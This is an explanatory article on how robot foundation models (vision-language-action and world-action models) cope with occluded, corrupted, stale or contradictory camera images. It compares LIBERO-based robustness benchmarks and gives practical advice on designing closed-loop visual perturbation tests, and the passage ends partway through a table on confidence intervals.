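# Visual robustness of robot foundation models: occlusion, corrupted interaction cues and stale camera frames

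## How robot foundation models turn camera images into actions

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Developers pretrain it on large collections of images, text, video or robot recordings, then adapt it to a particular robot with a modest number of demonstrations. Most of this work concerns manipulation, in which an arm with a gripper does tasks such as picking things up, opening drawers or folding towels.

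Robot foundation models fall into two main families. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy, meaning a system that turns a robot's measurements into its next movement. It is built on a pretrained vision-language model and maps images and an instruction to actions. A world-action model (WAM) also learns to predict future images or latent states, which are compressed numerical descriptions of a scene, and uses what it has learned to choose actions.

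Both run in a closed loop, where each action changes what the cameras record next, so an early error alters later inputs. On the usual simulated tasks, with clean and current images, the better-known models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark that disturbs the images while the model is acting, reports that six of these models often succeed when the target object is hidden from the cameras, but fail far more often when the gripper is hidden or one camera's images are delayed. Other studies that hide the object in different ways report large drops in performance, so it is unclear how widely this result holds.

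### One control cycle

A robot arm at a table might be given the instruction "pick up the black bowl and place it on the plate". The gripper approaches the bowl, grasps it, carries it to the plate and sets it down. The plate is the receptacle, the container or surface where the object must end up.

Two cameras cover the scene. The third-person camera is fixed and views the whole workspace, so its image shows where the bowl and plate are, but the gripper's fingers fill few pixels and the arm can block the view. The wrist camera is mounted on the arm and shows the fingers and the rim of the bowl at close range, but the plate may not appear in its image until the arm is nearly above it.

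Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) describe one such cycle in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their model, OpenVLA-OFT, receives an image from each camera, the instruction and, optionally, proprioception, the robot's own readings of its joint positions and gripper state. An encoder turns each image into 256 vectors, one per patch. Proprioception, when used, adds one more vector. The network processes these vectors together with the instruction and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of actions predicted from one observation. Each action consists of seven numbers, of which three move the gripper, three turn it and one opens or closes it. For the simulated arm, a chunk holds eight actions. The robot executes all eight, then the cameras supply new images and the cycle repeats.

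*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) gives the general form:

a(t), …, a(t+H−1) = π( o(t), ℓ, S(t) )

Here π is the policy, o(t) the images at step t, ℓ the instruction, S(t) the robot's recent states and H the length of the chunk.

When Kim and colleagues changed the original OpenVLA to predict a chunk of eight actions in one pass instead of one action at a time, its average success rate on simulated tasks rose from 76.5% to 90.2%, and on the longest tasks from 53.7% to 86.5%. They suggest that chunks limit the build-up of small errors. However, new images don't affect the robot's movements while it executes a chunk. Their physical two-armed robot executes chunks of 25 actions at 25 actions a second, so it moves for one second using one set of images. Some systems execute only the first part of each chunk and then predict a new one, so they respond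 to new images sooner. Computing a chunk also takes time (the inference delay), so even its first action is based on a slightly old observation.

A policy can use new images to correct its mistakes, but it may not do so. In the same physical experiments, another VLA, RDT-1B, sometimes missed a bowl and went on pouring ingredients into empty space. Kim and colleagues interpret this as relying too much on proprioception and too little on the cameras. A different model, π0, often recovered from a failed grasp by trying again.

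Developers mostly train these policies by imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce what a human demonstrator did, given the images recorded at that moment. If the bowl stands in nearly the same place in every demonstration, a policy that locates the bowl in the image and one that simply moves to the usual place will fit the data about equally well. The second policy has learned a spatial prior from the demonstrations, an expectation of where objects are.

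### Vision-language-action models and world-action models

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, set the two families side by side. A VLA models p(a | o, l), the probability of an action chunk a given the current observation o and the instruction l. Many WAMs put a predicted future in between:

p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) p(a | o, l, v) dv

where v stands for future images. The first factor predicts how the scene will look and the second selects actions that fit that future. For the bowl, the model would first generate a short clip of the gripper closing on the rim, then work out which movements lead to it. The integral runs over all possible futures, though in practice a model usually generates one.

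Many designs depart from this scheme. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) sorts the manipulation work alone into three broad groups. Only one of the six models in *LIBERO-VPro* generates future frames when it runs.

The three VLAs do not predict future images. OpenVLA-OFT, which has 7 billion parameters, outputs its action chunk in one pass. *π0* (2024) introduced π0 ("pi-zero"), which takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the joint angles. It produces a chunk by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into actions over several steps. Its successor π0.5, from *π0.5* (2025), also uses flow matching. According to π*0.6 (2025), π0.5 can also produce intermediate text for high-level reasoning.

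LingBot-VA is the WAM that does generate future frames. In *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a cycle in which the model first forecasts four compressed video frames, then infers sixteen actions that would lead from the present to that forecast. The model stops refining the video partway because a rough forecast is enough to infer the actions. After the robot has moved, real observations replace the predicted ones in the model's memory. This keeps the policy tied to what actually happened, but presumably also lets a corrupted image affect later cycles.

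FastWAM uses video prediction only in training. Yuan and colleagues train one network to predict future video and actions together, but block the action part from reading the future frames. They can then drop the video-prediction branch when the robot runs, and the model computes a chunk of 32 actions from the current images alone. (*LIBERO-VPro* lists FastWAM under "test-time imagination", which does not match this design.)

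*LaWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) falls between these two. Its model predicts a single latent visual subgoal, the image features it expects at the end of the action chunk, without generating an image of the future. Another component then generates actions from the current features and the subgoal.

Generating video takes time. On one type of graphics processor, Chen and colleagues measured 4,482 milliseconds per chunk for LingBot-VA, 486 for FastWAM, 220 for π0 and π0.5, and 187 for LaWAM. These times depend heavily on hardware and settings. Li and colleagues report about half a second for LingBot-VA on their machine with a shortened video forecast, and Yuan and colleagues report 190 milliseconds for FastWAM.

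Researchers disagree about whether the forecast is worth that time. On RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, Yuan and colleagues found 91.8% success without forecasts at run time and 90.6% and 91.3% for two variants that made them. Removing video prediction from training as well cut success to 83.8%. Li and colleagues report nearly the opposite for LingBot-VA on the same simulator, where success fell from 92.9% to 48.3% when video was used only as a training signal. The two results are hard to reconcile, but they come from different architectures, and LingBot-VA's action component was designed to use a forecast. *iWAM* (2026) argues that FastWAM's shortcut loses its benefit in unfamiliar settings. None of this work shows which family copes better with bad images.

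The six models are also no longer the latest versions in their lines. π0.6 has followed π0.5, and *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) presents LingBot-VA 2.0, which its developers pretrained from scratch instead of adapting an existing video generator.

### The LIBERO tasks and what 97% means

Most of the simulated evidence comes from LIBERO, a benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built to study robots that learn one task after another. It has 130 tasks, of which robustness studies typically use 40, in four suites of ten:

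- LIBERO-Spatial always asks for a bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls, and only their locations tell them apart.
- LIBERO-Object asks the robot to pick up and place a different object in each task.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes what the robot must do with them.
- LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, consists of ten tasks with longer sequences of actions.

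The running example belongs to the Spatial suite. For every task, people steered the simulated arm through 50 demonstrations. The simulator checks a short list of conditions, such as On(bowl, plate), and ends the trial when all of them hold. The success rate is the share of trials that meet all the conditions, so it doesn't reflect how neatly the arm moved or how close a failed trial came to succeeding.

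The table gives published success rates in per cent. The suite columns and the first average come from Chen and colleagues, and the last column is the undisturbed baseline in *LIBERO-VPro*.

| Model | Future prediction when running | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average, Chen and colleagues | Average, *LIBERO-VPro* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | none | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 | 97.0 |
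| π0 | none | 98.0 | 96.8 | 94.4 | 88.4 | 94.4 | 92.5 |
| π0.5 | none | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 97.2 |
| FastWAM | none (training only) | 98.2 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 98.8 |
| LingBot-VA | future frames | 98.5 | 99.6 | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.0 |
| LaWAM | one latent subgoal | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 98.6 | 98.5 |

With 50 trials for each of 40 tasks, 97% means about 60 failures in 2,000 trials. Chance alone can move this figure by roughly three quarters of a point either way. Differences between laboratories are larger, with π0 scoring 92.5% in one column and 94.4% in the other. LingBot-VA's scores might differ between columns because its developers had released only the Long version, so the *LIBERO-VPro* team trained the models for the other three suites themselves. Kim and colleagues tested several saved versions of each model and reported the best, which can also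 affect the scores. A gap of one or two points between models in this table should therefore carry little weight.

A more serious limit is that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks. Starting positions vary only slightly between trials. In Liu and colleagues' example scene file, the bowl's starting region is a square about five centimetres on a side. *AxisGuide* (2026) likewise maps a typical target region for each Spatial task, and the demonstrations place the bowl near it. A policy could therefore score well partly by remembering where to reach. The images are also complete and current throughout, so we can infer very little from the 97% score about performance when images are incomplete or out of date.

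The number carries over poorly to physical robots. Chen and colleagues had robots clear a table, a task with eight subtasks, in 50 trials per model and condition. LaWAM succeeded in 42% of trials, π0.5 in 28% and FastWAM in 6%. Much of that drop must come from the length of the task, so it is not a clean measure of visual weakness. Adding coloured light gives better evidence, because the task and the trained models stayed the same. Success fell to 24%, 10% and 0%, respectively.

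Kim and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on only the third-person image and the instruction. It reached 95.3% on LIBERO, compared with 97.1% for the version that also received the wrist image and robot state, so a policy trained without a wrist camera can do these tasks well. If a policy trained with two cameras fails when it loses one, the remaining image may still contain enough information for the task.

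### Four ways in which camera evidence goes wrong

Visual evidence can be missing, corrupted, late or contradictory between cameras. Each of these problems changes the policy's information about the bowl and plate without moving either object.

Evidence is missing when part of the scene, or a whole view, does not reach the policy. The most common cause is probably the robot's own arm, which passes between the third-person camera and the bowl as it reaches out. Clutter on the table also blocks the camera's view. Which part of the scene is hidden matters as much as how much is hidden. Hiding the bowl leaves the gripper in view, but hiding the gripper removes one of the three interaction cues: the visible gripper, the region where it touches the object, and the region where the object meets the receptacle.

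A corrupted image reaches the model, but its pixels no longer depict the scene properly. For example, a loose cable could briefly fill the picture with noise. *LIBERO-VPro* simulates this with bursts of noise or blackout across the full frame. A black frame could also count as missing evidence. There may be little difference for the network, because an encoder that expects two images still turns a black one into a full set of vectors.

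A stale frame is a valid camera image that shows an earlier moment than the one in which the robot is acting, for example because a busy computer or network delayed it. Stale frames are harder to notice because the picture itself can look normal. As the gripper closes on the bowl, a stale wrist image may still show the bowl several centimetres away, and the policy may respond with a movement that would have been right a moment earlier.

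Evidence is contradictory when the two cameras support different conclusions about the same moment. For example, if a cereal box hides a bowl from the third-person camera while the wrist camera still shows it clearly, the policy has to act on one view or the other. Contradictory evidence can overlap with missing evidence, as it does here, and with stale evidence, because a late camera will usually disagree with a current one. *LIBERO-VPro* separates contradictory from stale evidence by keeping both cameras synchronised in its contradiction tests.

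People can also cause any of these disturbances deliberately.

If the scene itself changes, for example because someone moves the bowl and puts a cup in its usual place, both cameras still capture the new layout correctly and on time. *LIBERO-VPro* also tests such changes. A policy that fails these tests did not make use of the accurate images it had, whereas a policy with a blocked or delayed camera may never have received them.

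## What standard robustness benchmarks leave out

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 make manipulation tasks harder by moving a camera, changing the lighting or blurring the picture, and success rates often drop sharply. Like LIBERO, nearly all of them still deliver every camera view on time and from the same moment, so even a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle a camera that lags or cuts out.

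### What an ordinary simulator assumes

In an ordinary simulated trial, the simulator renders an image from each camera and pauses until the policy has computed its actions, however long that takes. It then moves the arm and the objects. The images therefore show the same instant, and the scene has not changed when the robot starts to act on them. *LIBERO-VPro* describes this as the usual assumption that observations stay complete, synchronised and mutually consistent throughout a trial.

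Many benchmarks pause the simulation while the policy computes. According to *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026), RoboTwin does this, so a slow model is not penalised for its delay. The benchmark *Mind2Act World* (2026) does the same, as do some benchmarks with moving objects. *FoveaWAM* (2026) gives the example of a rolling ball that stays in place while a policy computes for 200 milliseconds, although a real ball would have travelled 18 centimetres in that time.

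Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLALagBench* that in static scenes like LIBERO's, a slower model only makes the task take longer. But this holds only if the robot waits for the model. Many robots carry on with the previous action chunk while the model computes the next one, so the arm has already left the position shown in the images by the time that chunk is ready.

An experiment in *Homeward* (2026), which proposes a way to restore images from a displaced camera to the view used in training, separates the effect of pausing from the effect of stale input. When the robot held still for a quarter of a second at each query, success with this method changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 points on the Goal and Long suites. When the robot never waited and the policy received images and joint readings a quarter of a second old, success fell by 38 to 70 points with the method and by 15 to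 48 points without it. A chunk of actions planned from a position the arm has already left repeats movements the arm has already made. Old images can therefore greatly reduce success even when only the robot is moving.

Moving targets make the problem worse. Wen and colleagues rebuilt four LIBERO tasks so that the target moves, and varied the computing time. With the target moving at 10 centimetres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another.

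Other 2026 benchmarks also account for the time a model takes to compute. *RoboDyna* (2026) runs each trial once with the simulator paused and once with the scene still moving. *Roboclock* (2026) stops the physics while the model computes, then advances the scene by the time the model took. *Reflex* (2026) adds the measured delay to the simulation, and *LIBERO-Dynamic* (2026) compares four ways of scheduling the computation. In all four, any delay affects the whole observation equally, so none tests a current wrist-camera image paired with an outdated third-person image, or the reverse.

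*Chronos Policy* (2026) comes closer. During training, it samples a frame rate and a delivery delay of up to 50 milliseconds separately for each sensor stream, so two streams can differ in age. However, it is a method for training policies, not a benchmark for comparing existing ones.

### LIBERO-Plus

The best-known robustness test built on LIBERO is LIBERO-Plus. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took the 40 usual tasks and applied seven kinds of change:

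- Object layout: they add objects from a pool of 416, or move and turn the target.
- Camera viewpoint: they move the third-person camera up to twice as far away, swing it around the scene or tilt it by 2 to 10 degrees.
- Robot starting state: the arm begins with its joints at unfamiliar angles.
- Language: a language model rewrites the instruction.
- Lighting: the colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
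- Background: the walls, floor or table get new textures.
- Sensor noise: the images show motion blur, poor focus, zoom blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass.

The final benchmark contains 10,030 tasks, selected from 14,000 candidates by discarding those that all or most models solved. This filtering lowers scores slightly. OpenVLA-OFT averages about 73% across the seven changes before filtering and 69.6% on the final benchmark.

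The table gives success rates in per cent before filtering for five of the ten models. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that produces actions as compressed tokens, and UniVLA is another VLA.

| Model | Unchanged | Viewpoint | Robot start | Language | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
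| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Across all ten models, moving the camera lowered scores by an average of 62 points and changing the arm's starting position lowered them by 60, compared with 23 for a new background. Fei and colleagues' headline result, a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, applies to π0, UniVLA and the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera. The standard OpenVLA-OFT never fell below 37%.

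The wrist camera accounts for much of that difference. When the viewpoint changed, OpenVLA-OFT reached 59.7% with a wrist camera and 16.8% without it. The version with the wrist camera also performed better under noise and poor lighting. Part of the viewpoint advantage comes from the test design, which moves only the third-person camera and leaves the wrist view as it was in training. The wrist camera did not help when the arm started in an unfamiliar position.

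Fei and colleagues also replaced images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when both views were black, but three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials when only the third-person view was black. This tests the effect of a missing camera, but the team ran it as a side experiment to explain the lighting results and did not include it in the benchmark.

A policy can also score well under a disturbance because it wasn't using the disturbed input. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points when its instructions were rewritten, but it had mostly been ignoring them. Deleting the instruction altogether hardly changed success on the Object suite, and naming a different object in the same scene reduced success to almost zero. Similarly, a policy that succeeds with its target hidden may not have been relying on seeing the target.

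Training a model on altered demonstrations helps with the kinds of changes they include. After further training on more than 20,000 such demonstrations, the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained jointly on all four suites scored 92.8% under new viewpoints, up from 55.6%. It scored only 30.3% from unfamiliar starting positions, which the new demonstrations did not include. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested this model on hardware faults. The retrained model did better than the original OpenVLA-OFT when the camera moved, but no better when the robot's calibration was off, a fault that doesn't change the image. Neither study tested late images, so it's unclear whether this training would help with them.

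### What the 2026 benchmarks add

LIBERO-Plus mostly changes one thing at a time, while a real workplace may have poor light, clutter and a displaced camera all at once. In a smaller experiment with pairs of changes, Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did worse than its results on the separate changes would predict. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stacks changes in five levels: small shifts in object position, larger shifts, a rearranged scene, altered or unfamiliar objects, and a reworded instruction. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLAs under combined changes. Their mean robustness score fell from 16.5 when the changes came from one category to 2.9 when they came from three. One of the models, SimpleVLA-RL, has a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO but scored 8.0% on VLA-GAUGE's separate test of tasks it had not been trained on.

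*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) widens the range of tasks. It has 28 tasks, 12 of them for two arms, and 19 kinds of change to the scene's appearance, the instruction, and the size and position of objects. The camera itself changes only in position or angle.

LIBERO-RIG keeps the tasks fixed and alters the robot's hardware and setup in 11 ways, such as a twisted camera mount, worn gripper pads or a control loop that runs at the wrong speed. Across eight models, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle severity and 50.9% at the highest. The control-loop fault affects timing, but the images still arrive on time, so it doesn't test how models handle stale frames.

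*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is the benchmark that comes closest to testing camera delay. It tested seven VLAs under 22 disturbances, each at three strengths. Occlusion, in which a randomly placed shape covers 10%, 20% or 40% of the image, was the most damaging. On average, the models kept only a third of their normal success rate.

LIBERO-MOR applies delay and dropout to the robot's commands, not to its camera frames. Commands arrive one, three or five steps late, or the simulator replaces 5%, 10% or 20% of them with a null command. A late command resembles a late observation, because in both cases the arm responds to a scene that has since changed. The models kept about 48% of their normal success under delayed commands, so timing matters. But the delay affects the information from both cameras equally, so the test doesn't cover cases where one camera's frames are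 current and the other's are stale.

On LIBERO-MOR, comparisons between disturbances are probably more reliable than the drops from normal performance. π0.5 succeeded in 97.0% of normal trials, but only 74.5% with very light image compression and 74.0% with noise that would be barely visible. It succeeded in 75.5% of trials with one extra object on the table and 93.0% with five. It is hard to see why light compression would lower success so much, or why five extra objects would do less harm than one. The normal and disturbed trials may have differed in some other way, which Chen and colleagues don't discuss.

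LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-RIG also give different results for proprioception errors. With errors in the gripper's reported position, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to between 52.0% and 11.5% on LIBERO-MOR, but Cui and colleagues measured 96.4%, almost the same as without the errors. Both teams used position errors of up to about five centimetres. Cui and colleagues found one possible explanation. The errors had little effect when only the policy received them, but an error of two centimetres halved the success rate when they added it to the controller's own estimate of the arm's position. Two tests with the same name can therefore measure different things if they introduce the error at different points.

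### Checking the published coverage table

*LIBERO-VPro* includes a table that compares it with ten earlier benchmarks on 12 kinds of disturbance. According to the table, none of the ten hides the gripper or contact region, removes a camera view, makes two views contradict each other or delays a camera. Three of them, including LIBERO-Plus and RobustVLA, are marked as partly covering temporary image corruption. Most of the remaining partial marks are for changes to the scene, such as distractor objects.

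*LIBERO-VPro* uses its own 12 categories as the columns of this table, so its benchmark fills every one. The table has no column for camera viewpoint, the most damaging change in LIBERO-Plus. In the comparison tables in LIBERO-Plus, Colosseum V2 and VLA-GAUGE, each paper's own benchmark is also the only one with full marks throughout. These tables can also conflict. Fei and colleagues list the original COLOSSEUM as having no language changes, while Morgan and colleagues list it as having them.

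The entries for LIBERO-Plus are mostly accurate. Partial credit for temporary corruption is fair, because the benchmark blurs images but does not describe faults that come and go during a trial. "No coverage" for a missing view is correct for the 10,030 tasks but omits the black-frame experiment. The entry for COLOSSEUM gives only partial credit, for distractors and changed object shapes. That fits the changes listed for its successor, which include extra objects and altered sizes but no timing faults, though the successor's list is only indirect evidence about the original.

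The next table applies the same check to the newer benchmarks, with LIBERO-Plus and *LIBERO-VPro* for comparison.

| Benchmark | Hides part of the image | Removes one view | Delays one camera | Other timing faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues | no | side experiment only | no | none |
| Colosseum V2, Morgan and colleagues | no | no | no | none |
| LIBERO-X, Wang and colleagues | no | no | no | none |
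| LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues | no | no | no | wrong control rate |
| LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues | yes, at random places | no | no | late or lost commands |
| VLALagBench, Wen and colleagues | no | no | no | whole observation late |
| *LIBERO-VPro* | yes, at chosen places | yes | yes | none |

*LIBERO-VPro* is the only one of these benchmarks that delays one camera while the other stays current, so nobody has yet independently checked its stale-camera results with the same kind of test.

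### How an average can hide a collapse

Most benchmarks summarise robustness as an average over all their conditions:

average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Here s₁ is the success rate under the first condition and K is the number of conditions. If a policy that normally succeeds 97% of the time fails completely under one of 22 disturbances, its average drops by only 97/22, or 4.4 percentage points.

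π0.5 on LIBERO-MOR is a real example. Under the strongest motion blur, it succeeded in 0.5% of trials, which is one trial in 200. Averaged with the two weaker levels of blur, this becomes 33.3%. The average for all ten visual disturbances is 56.2%, and the overall score is 62.7%, the highest of the seven models. Someone choosing a model by overall score would pick π0.5 and might then mount its camera on a fast-moving arm.

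Average success rates can also hide differences between models and between test conditions. In *LIBERO-VPro*, FastWAM averages 66.0% and LingBot-VA 67.3%, but with stale camera images their success rates are 17.0% and 34.5%. OpenVLA-OFT averages 56.4%, but its success rate is 91.3% with the target object masked and 16.2% with interaction cues masked.

The average also depends on which disturbances the designers chose to include. Ten of LIBERO-MOR's 22 disturbances are visual, so vision makes up 45% of the score whether or not a particular robot is likely to have camera problems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting results for each disturbance and strength alongside the overall score. For a robot on an unreliable network, the result for late images could matter more than all the others combined, but most of these benchmarks don't test late images.

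## How to set up a closed-loop visual perturbation test

Few benchmarks hide chosen parts of the image or delay a single camera, so anyone testing a policy against these faults will probably have to build the test. The tester first measures the policy with clean images, then decides which visual information to remove and alters the images on their way from the simulator to the policy. The tester keeps the strength and timing of the change and the affected camera fixed while repeating the trial from many starting positions. Recording how the robot moved also helps, because a robot can complete a task clumsily.

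*LIBERO-VPro*, from September 2026, is the most complete worked example. It has four dimensions and 12 categories. The last column of the table shows whether it treats success in a category as a measure of robustness or as a diagnostic score, which needs more interpretation.

| Dimension | Category | What the test does | Type of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual evidence degradation | Target-object masking | hides 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the object, or hides it on one of four schedules | diagnostic |
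| | Target-receptacle masking | does the same to the receptacle | diagnostic |
| | Interaction-cue masking | hides the gripper or one of the two contact regions | diagnostic |
| | Temporary corruption | fills the frame with black or noise for short periods | robustness |
| | View unavailability | removes one camera's view or puts another image in its place | robustness |
| Camera staleness | Camera staleness | delays one camera by three fixed amounts, freezes it or replays old frames | robustness |
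| Visual source consistency | Cross-view contradiction | makes one view disagree about an object's number, existence, position or state | diagnostic |
| | Prediction-reality divergence | feeds a model its own predicted frames | separate test |
| Task-relevant scene variation | Distractors | adds one of six kinds of competing or obstructing object | robustness |
| | Changed preconditions | closes a receptacle or changes an object's pose | robustness |
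| | Ambiguous state | makes an unchanged state hard to read from the image | diagnostic |
| | Changed geometry | deforms the target in four ways at three strengths | robustness |

These categories contain 96 experimental settings. A case is one setting applied to one task, and there are 3,296 cases. That is fewer than the 3,840 possible combinations (96 × 40), presumably because some settings make no sense for some tasks. For example, a plate can't be closed. With ten trials per case, six models would need 197,760 episodes (3,296 × 10 × 6). The paper reports about 196,000 because the prediction-reality divergence category requires generated future frames, which only LingBot-VA produces. If that category has one case for each of the 40 tasks, the other five models skip 400 episodes each, which brings the total to 195,760.

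### Record the clean baseline

The clean trials should use the same model version, time limit and number of actions per chunk as the disturbed ones. Their camera images should also pass through the same image-handling code, with the disturbance switched off. Otherwise a difference in image compression or resizing could look like an effect of the disturbance.

Comparing clean runs with published scores can reveal mistakes in the setup. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAIL-Bench, which cuts off cameras partway through simulated kitchen tasks. In the paper's clean runs, π0.5 succeeded 40.2% of the time, close to the 39.6% on the public leaderboard. NVIDIA's VLA, GR00T N1.5, reached 45.0%, compared with 43.0% in its original paper and 50.7% on the leaderboard. A gap of that size between clean runs of the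 same model is a reason to measure a new baseline instead of using a published one.

A robot with a blocked camera may need several attempts to grasp an object, so a strict time limit counts slow recoveries as failures.

### Choose what evidence to remove

The perturbation should test a specific question, such as whether the policy needs to see the bowl during the grasp. Hiding the bowl throughout the trial would not answer this question, because the policy also uses the bowl's image to approach it.

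A policy that still moves a hidden bowl to the plate may have seen the bowl through the other camera or reached for where the bowl usually is, so high success does not prove that the policy is robust. *LIBERO-VPro* therefore classifies five categories as diagnostic and interprets them together with related tests, such as moving the target.

Low success can be misleading too, because the policy may have needed the hidden evidence or the unfamiliar patch may have disrupted its behavior. A patch of the same size over an empty part of the table is a useful control. The mask can also give away information, since a patch with the exact outline of the bowl reveals where the bowl is.

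*LIBERO-VPro* warns against reading its diagnostic scores as simple measures of robustness, but it includes them in its overall averages, which differ by up to 11 points between models. Most of that gap comes from the diagnostic scores. Averaging only the six robustness categories narrows it to four points (50.6% to 54.6%) and moves π0.5 into first place.

### Intercept the images between simulator and policy

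LIBERO runs on robosuite, a robot simulation framework. According to robosuite's *Sensors* documentation page, the simulator renders an image from each chosen camera and adds it to a dictionary of observations, alongside the joint readings. A copy of a LIBERO evaluation script on Hugging Face takes the third-person and wrist images from this dictionary, rotates them by 180 degrees to match the training data and resizes them for the policy.

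The tester can alter the images anywhere between the dictionary and the policy. The physics engine does not use the images, and the success check uses object positions, so neither changes. The robot may move differently, which is what the test measures.

robosuite has built-in tools for this. robosuite's *Sim-to-Real Transfer* explains that each sensor stream has its own corrupting function, filter, sampling rate and delay, and that users can change these while the simulation runs. A tester can therefore delay the wrist camera and keep the third-person camera current. The simulator can also output a segmentation image, which labels the pixels belonging to each object and so gives the exact region to mask.

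Another option is to mask the camera images as they pass from the simulator to the model. *vla-eval* (2026) describes evaluation software that runs the two as separate programs connected over a network protocol. Masking code placed at that connection could work with several models without changes to any of them.

Small errors at this stage can spoil the test. A mask drawn for the original image will cover the wrong area if the code applies it after the rotation. The script waits for a few steps at the start of each trial while objects fall into place. If the delay buffer includes those steps, the policy's first images may show objects in mid-air.

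A simple check is to record the actions from one clean trial and replay them with the disturbance on. Because the replayed actions don't depend on the images, the objects should end up in the same places. If they don't, the disturbance has affected the physics or the simulator is not repeatable.

### Fix the severity, timing and camera

The severity of a mask is the share of the object's pixels it covers, and the severity of a stale frame is the age of the image. The tester should report that age in both control steps and milliseconds. The text of *LIBERO-VPro* does not give the lengths of its three fixed delays, so they are hard to compare with the lag of a real camera.

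A disturbance that lasts for the whole episode is the easiest to set up, but it can't show when the policy needed the missing evidence. *LIBERO-VPro* also times some masks around grasping or placement, and triggers some corruption during particular phases, from the approach to just before placement. This narrows down when the policy needed the evidence, but the test code must detect each phase from the simulator's state. If a policy never grasps the bowl, a disturbance planned for when it carries the bowl will never start. Those trials still count as failures, so the tester should record whether the disturbance began.

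Starting the perturbation at a fixed step avoids having to detect phases, but a fast robot may already be carrying the bowl when a slow one is still reaching for it. Jiang and colleagues instead cut the camera off at 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the same policy took in a clean run. If the clean run took 120 steps, the camera stops at step 36, 54 or 72. This method can only test starting positions from which the policy succeeded in a clean run.

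Action chunks also complicate timing. OpenVLA-OFT executes eight actions for each set of images, so a one-step blackout has only a one-in-eight chance of reaching the model. Jiang and colleagues solve this by discarding the rest of the current chunk when the camera stops and immediately querying the policy for new actions. However, this also interrupts a plan that might have worked. A control run with the same interruption and all cameras working would separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of losing the camera.

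Disturbing one camera shows whether the policy can use the other. Disturbing both shows how far it gets without that evidence from any view, but can't show which camera it relied on. A full design tests each camera alone and then both together, which triples the runs at each severity and starting time. MAIL-Bench disturbs the wrist camera, the third-person cameras or all of them at each of three starting times, giving nine disturbed runs for each clean success.

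### Image masks or physical occluders

A mask is easy to apply, covers an exact share of the object and leaves the scene unchanged. It can also follow the bowl as the robot carries it. But it doesn't look like anything a robot would normally see, and the choice of fill, such as black or blur, may affect the result.

A physical occluder looks more natural but takes more work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 2,000 such scenes for *LIBERO-Occ*, one for each of the 50 starting states in each of 40 LIBERO tasks. Their software reads the task file to find the object or receptacle to hide, then places another object on the line between the third-person camera and that target. It excludes occluders that could be confused with objects in the task. It also rejects a scene if the occluder hides too little or almost everything, collides with other objects, or prevents the original demonstration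 from succeeding when replayed.

They measure severity as

severity = (A_full − A_visible) / A_full

where A_full is the target's area in the image without the occluder and A_visible is the area still showing. They call the lowest quarter of scenes in each suite light and the highest quarter heavy. These labels therefore differ between suites. A light scene hides up to 60% of the target in the Spatial suite but only up to 37% in the Goal suite, so it is safer to compare the measured percentages.

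The replay shows that at least one successful path exists, but a policy may take a different path and hit the occluder. The occluder may also distract the policy. A lower success rate in a physical-occluder test can reflect collisions or distraction as well as the loss of visual evidence. The hidden area can also change during the trial, because the bowl may come into view once the robot lifts it.

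### Repeat over initial states

Ten trials say little about a success rate. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For an observed success rate p in n trials, it is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96. The table applies it to the same 80% success rate at four sample sizes.

| Successes | Trials | 95% Wilson interval | Example of this sample size |
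|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 49% to 94% | one *LIBERO-VPro* case |
| 40 | 50 | 67% to 89% | one task in a standard LIBERO test |
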